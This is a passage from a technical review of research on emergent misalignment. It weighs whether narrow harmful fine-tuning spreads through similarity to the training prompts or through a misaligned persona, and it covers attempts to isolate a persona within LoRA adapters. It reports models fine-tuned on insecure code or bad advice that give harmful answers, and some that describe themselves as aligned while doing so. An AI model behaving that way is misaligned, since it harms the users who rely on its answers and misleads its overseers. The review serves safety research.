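4. They fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100.
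5. They sorted the test prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and averaged the ratings in each bin.

Across twelve fine-tunes covering six models and four datasets, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07 for the same models, so the correlation is not simply due to prompts that the models already answered badly.

That figure is for bins of 20 prompts, though, and averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts. It also comes from the layer with the best correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. The three advice datasets also had a confound that insecure code did not, because their closest prompts tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

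Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict harmlessness scores after fine-tuning for individual questions. They took each test prompt's activation from the model before fine-tuning, projected it onto 150 random directions, and fitted a linear model to the squared projections. On questions left out of the fit, this explained 22 to 52% of the variance in the scores. Activations from the model with only pre-training worked about as well. But the fit doesn't use the training prompts, so it may only reflect that some questions tend to get harmful answers from almost any damaged model.

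Their second measurement is closer to the single-layer arithmetic. For each prompt, they computed the shift in activation by subtracting the activation before fine-tuning from the activation after. They then tried to rebuild each test prompt's shift using only the 128 main directions among the training prompts' shifts. At the last token of the prompt, the rebuilt shifts matched the real ones with a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9. Fine-tuning had therefore moved activations on the test prompts in much the same directions as on the training prompts.

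The match was better for test prompts that already overlapped more with the training prompts. Halfway through the network, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when random directions replaced those of the training prompts. The relationship was much weaker in the last layer (26%) and when Zhang and colleagues averaged over all of a prompt's tokens. They tested only three combinations of model, training data and test set, all with adapters on Qwen models. A strengthened persona would also move many prompts in a common direction, so the result fits both views.

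### Format, length and harmless data

If the spread depends on how the model represents the data, changing the data's format but not its content should change the spread. Li and colleagues turned bad medical advice into Python functions that return the same advice, and turned insecure code into answers to ordinary questions. The code format produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment than the advice format. This is the expected result if the spread depends on similarity to the training data, because the evaluation questions are also conversational. A defender of the persona view could reply that a function with a wrong rule in it looks more like a bug than like malice.

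The model's misalignment direction also varied with format. In a Qwen model, the directions from fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on odd aesthetic preferences, both in chat format, had a cosine similarity of 0.80. The similarity was 0.46 between the directions from bad medical advice in chat format and the same advice written as code. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned an Olmo model on bad medical advice and removed a misalignment direction from its activations as it answered. Removing the direction found in that model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the one from an insecure-code fine-tune raised them to 15.3%. In the similar experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, removing the direction from a different fine-tune merely failed to help.

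*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, in large part because response lengths differed between the datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on chemistry answers written by people on an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. This result, which they mention only briefly, may be the hardest for the persona view to explain, because a well-liked chemistry answer gives little reason to think its author is malicious. Some of the effect must come from fine-tuning itself, perhaps because it overwrites part of the earlier safety training.

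Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a direct request to play a villain. They gave four models either an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers, and tested them on all 2,000 prompts:

| Method | Average harmfulness | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

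They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the results behind the averages differ widely between models. With the evil system prompt, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, and the Olmo figure is almost the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The comparison is also evidence only against a persona that is equally strong for every prompt. If fine-tuning strengthens a persona more for some prompts than for others, as Zhao and colleagues' work on system prompts suggests, harmfulness could fall with distance even if a persona were causing it.

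Distance also fails to predict some of the variation in harmfulness. When Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, the harmfulness ratings had an average spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model, but their correlation with distance was only about −0.1. A direction fitted to the ratings did better (0.53 to 0.75), but fitting it requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it is less useful for predicting the results in advance.

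### The line between in-domain and out-of-domain rates

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* addresses the question using only the models' behaviour. Olina Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one of which, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer. They studied two personas. For unsafe advice, they trained on medicine or extreme sports and also tested on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sports. They varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, along with the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the LoRA rank and other settings.

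For each pair of domains, the results fell close to the line

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) = α + β Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β measures how much the out-of-domain rate rises as the in-domain rate rises, and α sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%. With all five models pooled, the line explained 97% of the variance when the models were trained on medicine and tested on DIY.

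A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth less well. The median share of variance explained was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than guessing the left-out model's own average. The main exception was OLMo, which had a slope of 0.16 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

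Most tuning choices moved a model along the line without changing the line itself. Across LoRA ranks and settings for weight decay (a penalty on large weights), slopes differed by at most 0.13. Reducing the spread in these ways therefore mostly means teaching the model less of the trained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The biggest advantage they found was about 2 points out of 100 on their 320 harmfulness questions.

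Choosing which layers to train did change the line. With training on medicine and testing on DIY, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. The late-layer slope was lower for all ten pairs of domains. For an example, assume that α is −0.8 in both cases. An in-domain rate of 84% is 0.99 standard deviations above the middle, so

- early layers: −0.8 + 0.63 × 0.99 = −0.18, a rate of 43%
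- late layers: −0.8 + 0.37 × 0.99 = −0.43, a rate of 33%

The benefit depends on how well the model has learned the behaviour:

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, early layers | Out-of-domain rate, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 84% | 43% | 33% |

Below 50%, the shallower line gives more spread. The actual intercepts differ too, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared early-layer and late-layer runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. The median advantage for late layers was only 2 points across all 1,450 comparisons, but 28 points when both in-domain rates were at least 50%.

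For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the out-of-domain rate was about equal to the in-domain rate. One possible reason is that the questions are similar across domains. In the paper's printed examples, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, whether about law or medicine. If all the sycophancy questions follow this pattern, changing the subject may hardly affect the model's response.

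Explaining the line does not require a persona. Earlier researchers had found the same kind of line for the accuracy of classifiers. Mukherjee and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. The results again fell roughly on lines, with steeper slopes for earlier layers. Finding an answer in a passage involves no change of character, so both the line and the effect of depth look like general facts about fine-tuning.

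Personas may still play a part in unsafe advice, because a line relating two rates doesn't show what inside the model connects them. The test domains also all consist of requests for advice, which are closer to medicine than a question about ruling the world is. The judge was lenient too, marking 25.4% of a large sample of answers unsafe, while the stricter scoring of Betley and colleagues marked 4.3%. The early-layer slopes remained steeper under the stricter scoring.

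### Too much training

A related explanation attributes the spread to training that continues after the model has learned the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o and of 12 open-weight models on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o became misaligned. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one.

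They then tested copies of the open models saved during training. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy with no significant difference between the insecure and secure versions had learned an average of 93% of the task. In one DeepSeek run, this copy came after 8 of 40 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein infer that a model solves the narrow task first and that further updates then affect related behaviour. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training partway, but a learning rate of 0.03 times the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

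This could still fit the line, on which less spread means less learning, because near the top of the scale a small change in the in-domain rate is a large change in standard deviations. With α = −0.8 and a slope of 0.63, a drop from 99.9% to 98% in-domain lowers the out-of-domain rate from 87% to 69%. Stopping early could therefore reduce spread substantially with little apparent loss of learning, even if the model stayed on the line. The comparison is loose, since Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress on a code-security score instead of a rate.

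Their method probably makes the onset look later than it is. They counted a copy as safe if the difference was not statistically significant, and a small real difference can easily miss that threshold. Nadaf found that even the first training step makes misaligned answers slightly more likely. Misalignment may therefore build up from the start and become detectable only later.

Bad medical advice is the clear counterexample. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and no run could keep 90% of the task without misalignment. They attribute this to the overlap between medical harm and the test sentences, many of which concern safety. Their truthfulness results fit that explanation. After training on code, truthfulness fell in step with task progress far more than general alignment did, and writing insecure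 code without saying so is arguably a kind of deception. Similarity between the training task and the test may therefore explain more here than overtraining does.

### Damage to the model's personas

Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and stay in character. This damage can occur while a bad persona grows stronger, but it can also produce erratic answers that only look like a bad persona.

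They had four models play 100 characters, such as a guide specialized in Himalayan flora, and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose an extreme rating (0 or 5) 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Each character also answered the same question less consistently when asked repeatedly, with the consistency score falling by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. GPT-4o could still follow the answer format perfectly in a simple lookup task, so the cause is not a general failure to follow instructions.

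One comparison is direct evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on insecure code selects a toxic character. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models' scores for care and fairness were low. Most of the insecure-code models, which were given no character to play, gave high scores on nearly everything, including care and fairness. A toxic character would be expected to give low scores for those two, unless it was lying.

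The evidence for collapse as a specific cause is weaker, because training on secure code also produces most of the loss in consistency. The training settings were harsh for some models. On ordinary questions, Qwen3-235B's coherence score fell from 99 to 46 after training on secure code and to 51 after training on insecure code. The model's activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. This drop was 7 percentage points greater than with secure code in the last layer, but only half a point greater when averaged over all layers. Each condition had one training run.

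### Whether the accounts conflict

In the single-layer formula, the overlaps xᵢ · x determine which prompts a fine-tune affects, and the corrections cᵢ determine how the answers change. Explaining the spread by distance from the training prompts is a claim about the overlaps. The persona view is mainly a claim about the corrections, since it holds that thousands of bad answers share a kind of author. Both could be true of the same fine-tune, and similarity between prompts may even depend partly on personas, because a model's representation of a prompt could include the kind of speaker likely to answer it.

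The distance between training and test prompts can't by itself explain what kind of misalignment appears. Wang and colleagues used obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same health questions. The training prompts were therefore the same distance from any test prompt, yet the two sets of answers led to different kinds of misbehaviour. Nadaf found that keeping a persona subspace out of the activations during training left no misaligned answers, which also suggests that the shared change depends on something related to character, at least in one model.

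The security-course control is less decisive than it appears because it changes the prompts as well as the implied intent. A model could learn to write insecure code when someone mentions a course, and ordinary questions are less similar to those prompts than to ones that don't mention a course.

Simple versions of both views don't easily explain how fine-tuned models describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet for more than 90% of questions,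 the legal and security models gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries. A single malicious character would probably not describe itself in both ways. Similarity between the datasets doesn't obviously predict the split either, since legal advice resembles financial advice more than it resembles code. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description.

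None of these studies reports removing the persona subspace from the activations before computing distances, which would be a direct way to separate the two views. If distance still predicted harmfulness as well as before, similarity would explain the spread without personas. If the correlation mostly disappeared, the two views would describe the same mechanism.

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona for every prompt, misalignment should level off above the original model's rate as prompts become less similar to the fine-tuning data. If the spread depends only on similarity, misalignment should fall to the original rate. A correlation coefficient can't distinguish these patterns. To test whether collapse is necessary for emergent misalignment, Costa and Vicente suggest adding an objective to harmful fine-tuning that keeps the model's in-character questionnaire answers close to the original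 ones. If the assistant still became harmful, collapse would not be necessary.

These tests would need a common training procedure, because Li and colleagues trained all the weights, Zhang and colleagues trained adapters, and Costa and Vicente used settings that left some models barely coherent. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues already provides such a procedure.

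## Whether a trained adapter can be split into a task part and a persona part

One way to compare the two views is to try to split an adapter into a task part and a persona part. A weight update, like any matrix, can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so a split is only useful if the parts have different effects. Removing the persona part should lower the out-of-domain rate and leave the in-domain rate roughly unchanged, and removing the task part should do the reverse.

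Two papers from 2026 propose ways to find the task and persona parts of an adapter, but their results point to opposite conclusions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the persona is the largest piece of the update. Nadaf removed a persona component from three trained adapters and found no selective effect on misalignment.

### Why the raw adapter matrices are the wrong place to look

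It is tempting to look for the persona in the columns and rows of an adapter's two matrices, B and A. But B and A are not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so the pair BG and G⁻¹A gives exactly the same update, and the same model, as B and A. The simplest case is doubling B and halving A. In a rank-2 adapter, G can also mix the two columns of B, so a column that seems to hold the persona in one version of the file may hold a blend of persona and task in another.

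Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid the problem by working with the singular value decomposition of ΔW, which all these versions share. They get it without ever forming the full matrix:

1. Write B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each R is only r × r.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R₁R₂ᵀ.
3. Decompose M into its singular vectors and singular values.
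4. Multiply the left singular vectors by Q₁ and the right ones by Q₂. The results are the singular vectors of ΔW, and the singular values are those of M.

Han and colleagues trained networks to identify the facial attributes in an image model's training pictures from its adapter alone. Networks given the raw B and A scored at most 15.6% (macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all attributes equally). Their own network, which is given the singular pieces, scored 50.4%, and an earlier design, built so that G does not affect its output, scored 48.6%.

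The decomposition still isn't unique, because the signs of a piece's two singular vectors can flip together, and any rotation among pieces with equal singular values is equally valid. Task components of similar size therefore can't be identified individually, even if the group as a whole is well defined.

### The case that the persona is the largest piece

Training changes a weight matrix by adding up gradients from the examples. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split the gradient from example i into two parts:

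gᵢ = Sᵢ + Tᵢ

Sᵢ pushes the model towards the persona, and Tᵢ contains everything else, mainly the task. They then make three assumptions:

- **The persona is coherent.** Every example pushes along the same rank-1 matrix, so Sᵢ = αᵢ u vᵀ. Here v is the input pattern that triggers the persona, u is the output that expresses it, and αᵢ is a positive number that varies between examples and has mean ᾱ.
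- **The task is complex.** Tᵢ is an average task gradient μ_T plus independent noise of typical size τ. The average spreads over r_T components of about equal size. In insecure code, for instance, each kind of vulnerability would contribute a component.
- **The persona is surprising.** ᾱ is much larger than ‖μ_T‖_F and than τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The Frobenius norm ‖μ_T‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

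The third assumption needs the most justification. The argument for it is that the model can already write code, so the task produces moderate gradients, but the model assigns a low probability to code written by a saboteur, so the persona produces larger ones. Safety training has also just suppressed such characters, which lowers that probability further. An educational persona might already be quite probable under the model, in which case the theorem would not apply.

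Let u₁ and v₁ be the singular vectors of the largest piece of ΔW. The theorem states that

|u₁·u| |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖_F / (ᾱ√r_T) − a noise term

The noise term is proportional to τ/(ᾱ√N), so it matters less in larger datasets. A value of 1 on the left means the largest piece has exactly the persona's input and output directions.

Suppose the task has 25 components of size 1 and the persona has size 20. Then ‖μ_T‖_F = √25 = 5 and √r_T = 5, so the bound is 1 − (2 × 5)/(20 × 5) = 0.9 before noise. To prove the bound for these numbers, call the product on its left side c. The largest singular value, per example, is at least the value of ΔW along the persona's own directions, which is at least 20 − 1 = 19 because interference from the task subtracts at most 1. It is also at most 20c + 1, because the persona contributes 20c along u₁ and v₁ and the task contributes at most 1, the size of its largest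 component. So 20c + 1 ≥ 19, which gives c ≥ 0.9.

Changing the numbers shows what each assumption does:

| Persona size | Task components | Guaranteed value of c, before noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 of size 1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1 of size 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25 of size 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25 of size 1 | 0 |

These are worst cases. If the persona's directions are perpendicular to those of every task component, the decomposition recovers the persona exactly as long as the persona is larger than each task component, even at size 2. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also prove a version for personas with several directions, which compares the persona with the largest task component instead of the whole task average. For the first row, this version puts u₁ within about 3 degrees of u.

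The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a simplified kind of training, in which the update is a sum of gradients whose persona part keeps the same direction and average strength throughout. In real training, the persona gradient should weaken once the model has adopted the persona, while the model still has details of the task to learn. The persona part could then make up most of the early updates and still be a modest part of the total update.

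The theorem applies to whatever the examples share that the model gave low probability, which could be a format or an answer length instead of character. If the persona and a task component respond to the same input pattern, their sum is 20uvᵀ + tvᵀ = (20u + t)vᵀ. This is a single rank-1 matrix, so no decomposition of ΔW can separate them.

### What the largest piece does in real adapters

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with rank-16 adapters on 196 weight matrices. When they trained on bad medical advice, the largest component of each matrix's update held 60.2% of the variance on average, and its singular value was 2.3 times the next one. For politically right-leaning financial posts from Reddit, the figures were 63.4% and 2.8. Each later singular value was only 1.1 to 1.4 times the next. They report a gap for insecure code too, but give no figures for it.

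The theory predicts this pattern of one dominant piece and a smooth tail, but the persona may not be as dominant as the theorem requires. If the first singular value is the persona's size and the second is that of the largest task component, their ratio in the average medical matrix is 2.3, and the theorem guarantees an overlap of only 1 − 2/2.3 = 0.13. In the best case, in layer 14, the ratio is 7 and the guarantee is 0.71. The actual overlap could be high in both cases, but the theorem doesn't establish that for most matrices. There is also no matching spectrum for good medical advice, so we can't tell whether the gap between the first two singular values reflects a bad adviser or is typical of adapters trained on advice.

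Other work suggests that the largest pieces can hold a task. The WeightWatch method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) is based on the claim that the main singular directions of ΔW encode the key capabilities that fine-tuning introduced. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognize flowers, and the top singular vectors of the update corresponded to concepts such as alpine flowers and camellias. Size alone therefore can't identify a persona. This result is consistent with the theorem, since flower photographs come with no surprising persona.

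A researcher can also inspect a piece by translating its left singular vector into the words it makes more likely. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes doing this for the top four vectors of each matrix that writes to the residual stream, in both directions because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary. The words could suggest what a piece is for, but showing whether the model's behaviour depends on the piece requires removing it.

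Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' main behavioural evidence comes from retraining the model with gradients that can't add to the identified piece. This eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept most of the task skill. But retraining produces a new fine-tune, so the result isn't evidence about the parts of the old one. Their closest test on a finished model removed the direction u₁ from its activations in 10 of the 28 layers as it answered.

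For the medical model, this reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.3%, though the model also refused 65 of the 800 general prompts. Its score for giving the kind of medical advice it was trained to give fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5, and it engaged with only 33% of the medical questions. The direction evidently affected both the misaligned general answers and the trained medical advice.

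The political model gave a more encouraging result. Fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. Deleting the direction lowered it to 0.416, undoing about 42% of the increase, and did not reduce the quality of the model's financial advice (0.82 out of 5, compared with 0.77). But neither test included a random direction as a control. Deleting a direction from the activations also removes the original model's contribution along it, whereas subtracting that component from the adapter would leave the original contribution intact.

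### The case that removing a persona component does little

Nadaf started from the persona subspace that he had extracted from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. It has up to four directions at each of three layers (18, 24 and 30). Combined, they give a matrix P with 5,120 rows and 12 perpendicular columns of length 1. The persona component of an update is then

ΔW_persona = P(PᵀΔW)

and the rest, ΔW − ΔW_persona, is the task component. PᵀΔW picks out what the update writes along the twelve persona directions, and multiplying by P turns the result back into a full-sized matrix.

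He applied this to three published adapters, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The edit covers the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part. He compared four versions of each adapter:

- the full adapter
- the adapter without its persona component
- the adapter without a random component of the same size
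- the persona component alone

Nadaf measured margins, his gauge of a model's preference for bad answers over good ones, on unrelated questions (broad) and on questions from the adapter's own subject (narrow). Removing the persona component lowered them as follows, in nats, the unit of natural logarithms:

| Adapter | Fall in broad margin | Fall in narrow margin | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
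| Medicine | 0.03 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.016 |
| Finance | 0.15 | 0.12 | +0.03 | 0.80 |
| Sports | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.088 |

A useful edit would reduce broad misalignment clearly more than it reduces the narrow behaviour. Removing the component from the medical adapter reduced the narrow behaviour more than the broad misalignment, and this was the only difference distinguishable from zero.

All these changes are tiny compared with the effect of the adapters, each of which had raised the broad margin by about 30 nats. They are tiny because the persona component made up only about 0.3% of the update. Removing it undid 0.1 to 0.5% of the rise, roughly in proportion to its size. The random component was not an entirely clean control, because removing it also moved the broad margin in two of the three adapters. The persona component alone did not preserve the narrow behaviour in any of them,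 which is unsurprising given its small size.

Even 0.3% may overstate how much of the persona this component captures. A random 12-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space would capture 12/5,120, or about 0.23%, of a matrix's squared size. Nadaf reports the share as "Frobenius mass" without saying whether it is squared. If it is, the persona subspace captured hardly more than a random one would. If it isn't, a random subspace would capture about 4.8%, far more than the persona subspace did. Either way, the adapters' updates were not concentrated along the persona directions. The experiment therefore shows only that this projection fails to find the persona in the update, which could still have a separable persona part.

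### The separability probe

Nadaf also tested whether a disposition to be misaligned can be separated from the ability to portray a bad character, using the original model with no adapter. He extracted one subspace by describing the assistant itself as misaligned or aligned, and another by keeping the assistant helpful and asking it to quote either a villain or a neutral character. He then removed the part of the disposition's direction that lay in the subspace for portraying villains. Between 98.6% and 99.4% of the direction remained, so it is nearly perpendicular to that subspace.

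The next step was to project the remaining direction out of six of the original model's weight matrices, and to do the same with three other directions for comparison. "Expression" is the margin for writing a bad character on request:

| Direction removed | Fall in broad margin | Fall in expression margin | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition without the villain part | 0.23 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
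| Disposition as extracted | 0.42 | 0.83 | −0.41 |
| Main villain direction | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.75 |
| Random | – | – | −0.12 |

Selectivity is the fall in misalignment minus the fall in the ability to write villains, so a positive value would mean that the edit reduced misalignment more. For the direction of interest, selectivity was −0.23, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.35. So although the two directions are almost perpendicular in the activations, they did not yield an edit that affects one behaviour and spares the other.

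The probe has limited power to detect such an edit. It has 195 questions for broad misalignment and 120 for expression, but many are variants of one another, leaving only 75 and 24 independent items. When the interval is calculated from independent items, it extends beyond the range that Nadaf had set in advance as negligible. The smallest effect the probe could reliably detect also lies outside that range. So the probe found no separation, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

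This probe also tests something different from the adapter question, because portraying a villain is a different skill from writing insecure code or giving medical advice, and the original model had very little misalignment to remove. Both this probe and the adapter experiment used only margins, so no judge read any answers from an edited model.

There is a similar negative result for safety training. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites earlier findings that safety-related and usefulness-related directions overlap substantially in both weights and activations. The title of *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) states the same conclusion. These findings suggest that broad dispositions don't generally occupy their own subspace, though refusing dangerous requests isn't the same as having a persona.

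### Why both results can be true

The two decompositions identify the persona part differently. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take the largest direction in the update and infer that it is the persona. Nadaf starts with activation directions known to affect the persona and assumes that the update writes along them. In the worked example, the persona accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the update's squared size. In the measured adapters, the component along the persona subspace is about 0.3%. Both figures could describe the same adapter if u₁ is nearly perpendicular to the columns of P.

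This could easily happen if fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already has. For example, layer 20 of the original model might write along a persona direction p whenever it reads a signal f that normally appears only in stories about villains. Fine-tuning could then make the model misaligned by teaching layer 10 to write f after every prompt. The activations would move along p, and projecting p out of them would stop the misalignment. But subtracting the component along p from the update ΔW would do nothing, because ΔW contains only f and the original layer 20 weights write along p.

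The gradient for a writing matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and δ is the change in its output that training promotes. If training promotes more activation along p at some later layer, then δ is Jᵀp, where J describes how the later activation responds to a small change at the earlier layer. This equals p only if the layers in between leave the activation unchanged. Nadaf calls the corresponding direction in weight space the functional pullback. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model per test question. He did not compute it, so he limits his negative conclusion to the simpler projection.

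*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives a related reason to expect a mismatch. Fine-tuning a layer changes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, whereas steering after the layer changes the whole stream, including what earlier layers added. As a result, neither intervention can always reproduce the effect of the other.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The steered behaviour often reverted substantially, but fine-tuning undid only 0.4% of the weight edit on average and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random directions, but mostly in ways that would not reverse the edit. Checking only whether the edit was reversed could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

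Nadaf did find directions in which the updates are concentrated. He extracted eight shared directions, which he calls the write core, from the output matrices (B) of the three published adapters. In a new fine-tune on reckless financial advice, 17.1% of the squared size of the B matrices lay in this core, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. This approach is closer to looking for the largest piece, since it starts from what adapters write rather than from what the activations represent. He has never removed the core from a finished adapter.

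Calling the write core a persona would be premature. One of the three adapters behind it was also trained on financial advice, so some of the overlap may come from the shared subject. Nadaf did not build a core from harmless fine-tunes for comparison. The exact figure of 17.1% also depends on how the adapter happens to be factored, because replacing B with BG changes how much weight each of its columns gets, though that alone is unlikely to produce an overlap a hundred times the chance level.

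### What adapter spectra and learned features add

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether an adapter's singular values and vectors reveal what it was trained for. He trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, some on good answers and others by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. For the DPO adapters, he reversed the preferences so that the model came to favour either harmful or unhelpful answers.

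A simple classifier told all the categories apart perfectly. Paul found that the main axis of variation among the DPO updates separated the harmful updates from the unhelpful ones and had almost no correlation with the length of training. The overall size of an update did not reveal its objective. The direction of an update therefore seems to carry information about the kind of behaviour the training rewarded.

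But this only identifies whole adapters, not parts of one. The harmful and unhelpful adapters also learned from different sets of conversations, so the axis may partly reflect subject matter. The test sets had only 2 to 5 adapters per category. And a visible difference in the weights did not always mean harmful behaviour. The classifier flagged adapters from both kinds of reversed training, but they behaved differently on a benchmark of harmful requests. Those trained to be harmful complied 26.6% of the time, while those trained to be unhelpful complied 15.3% of the time, not much more than the healthy ones (11.2%).

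The classifier failed completely on ten adapters that Paul built by writing a steering direction into the weights without any training. It rated all ten healthier than every DPO adapter, but none of them could produce coherent text at any strength. Copying a direction from activations into weights evidently doesn't recreate what training does.

Paul also compared the left singular vectors of the updates with the activation directions that best separated the two objectives. The highest cosine was about 0.098, and the average alignment was 0.015, which is about what random vectors of that length would give. The comparison isn't a fair test of whether weights and activations use different directions, because his adapters changed only the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The left singular vectors of those matrices describe queries and values, not additions to the residual stream,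 so there is no reason to expect them to align with directions in it.

A sparse autoencoder could in principle find a persona among an adapter's effects without assuming that those effects are perpendicular to each other. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on general instructions and recorded how the adapter changed the activations at six layers. Autoencoders trained on these changes reconstructed new ones with relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65. Existing autoencoders for the original model had errors above 1, which is worse than predicting no change.

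Prasanth K concludes that adapters may use features that autoencoders built for the original model can't detect. If so, a persona search that relies on the original model's features, like OpenAI's, could miss part of what fine-tuning does. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because those autoencoders were trained on complete activations, and differences between activations were unfamiliar input for them.

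The new features also had a median cosine of about 0.066 with their closest match among 16,384 old ones, which is about what a random vector would have in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The paper treats this as slightly above chance because it takes the chance level to be zero. The typical new feature may capture something new, or training may have barely moved it from its random starting point. The study involved no persona, so it can't show whether a persona would get its own feature.

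### Editing the pieces of a finished adapter

The most direct test of the theorem would be to subtract the largest piece from a finished adapter and ask the model the usual questions. None of these studies reports this test, but researchers have edited singular pieces for other purposes, and their results suggest it is feasible.

The closest precedent is *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), which studies forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. The tuned matrix W + ΔW sometimes has large singular vectors, called intruder dimensions, that resemble none of those in W. Scaling them down after training greatly reduced forgetting and hardly affected accuracy on the new task. Scaling down original singular vectors of similar size made forgetting worse, so the benefit depended on which vectors were scaled down. A follow-up paper, *The Intruder Threshold* (2026), reports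 that edits of equal size caused up to 240 times as much forgetting in layers predicted to have intruders as in other layers.

A trained adapter can contain components that matter much more for a side effect than for the task. It is not known whether this holds when the side effect is misalignment. Also, an intruder dimension belongs to the whole tuned matrix, so it may not match the largest component of the update.

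Adapters also tolerate changes to the sizes of their pieces. In *Spectral Surgery* (2026), reweighting the singular values of trained adapters without changing their directions improved the task score in seven of eight cases. The largest gain was from 74.0% to 78.4% on a test of common-sense questions, though these results use the best of several editing rules in each case. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) describes a simpler edit that evens out the singular values and needs no data. Neither edit was designed to change a persona, but both suggest that the model can work without the exact sizes set by training.

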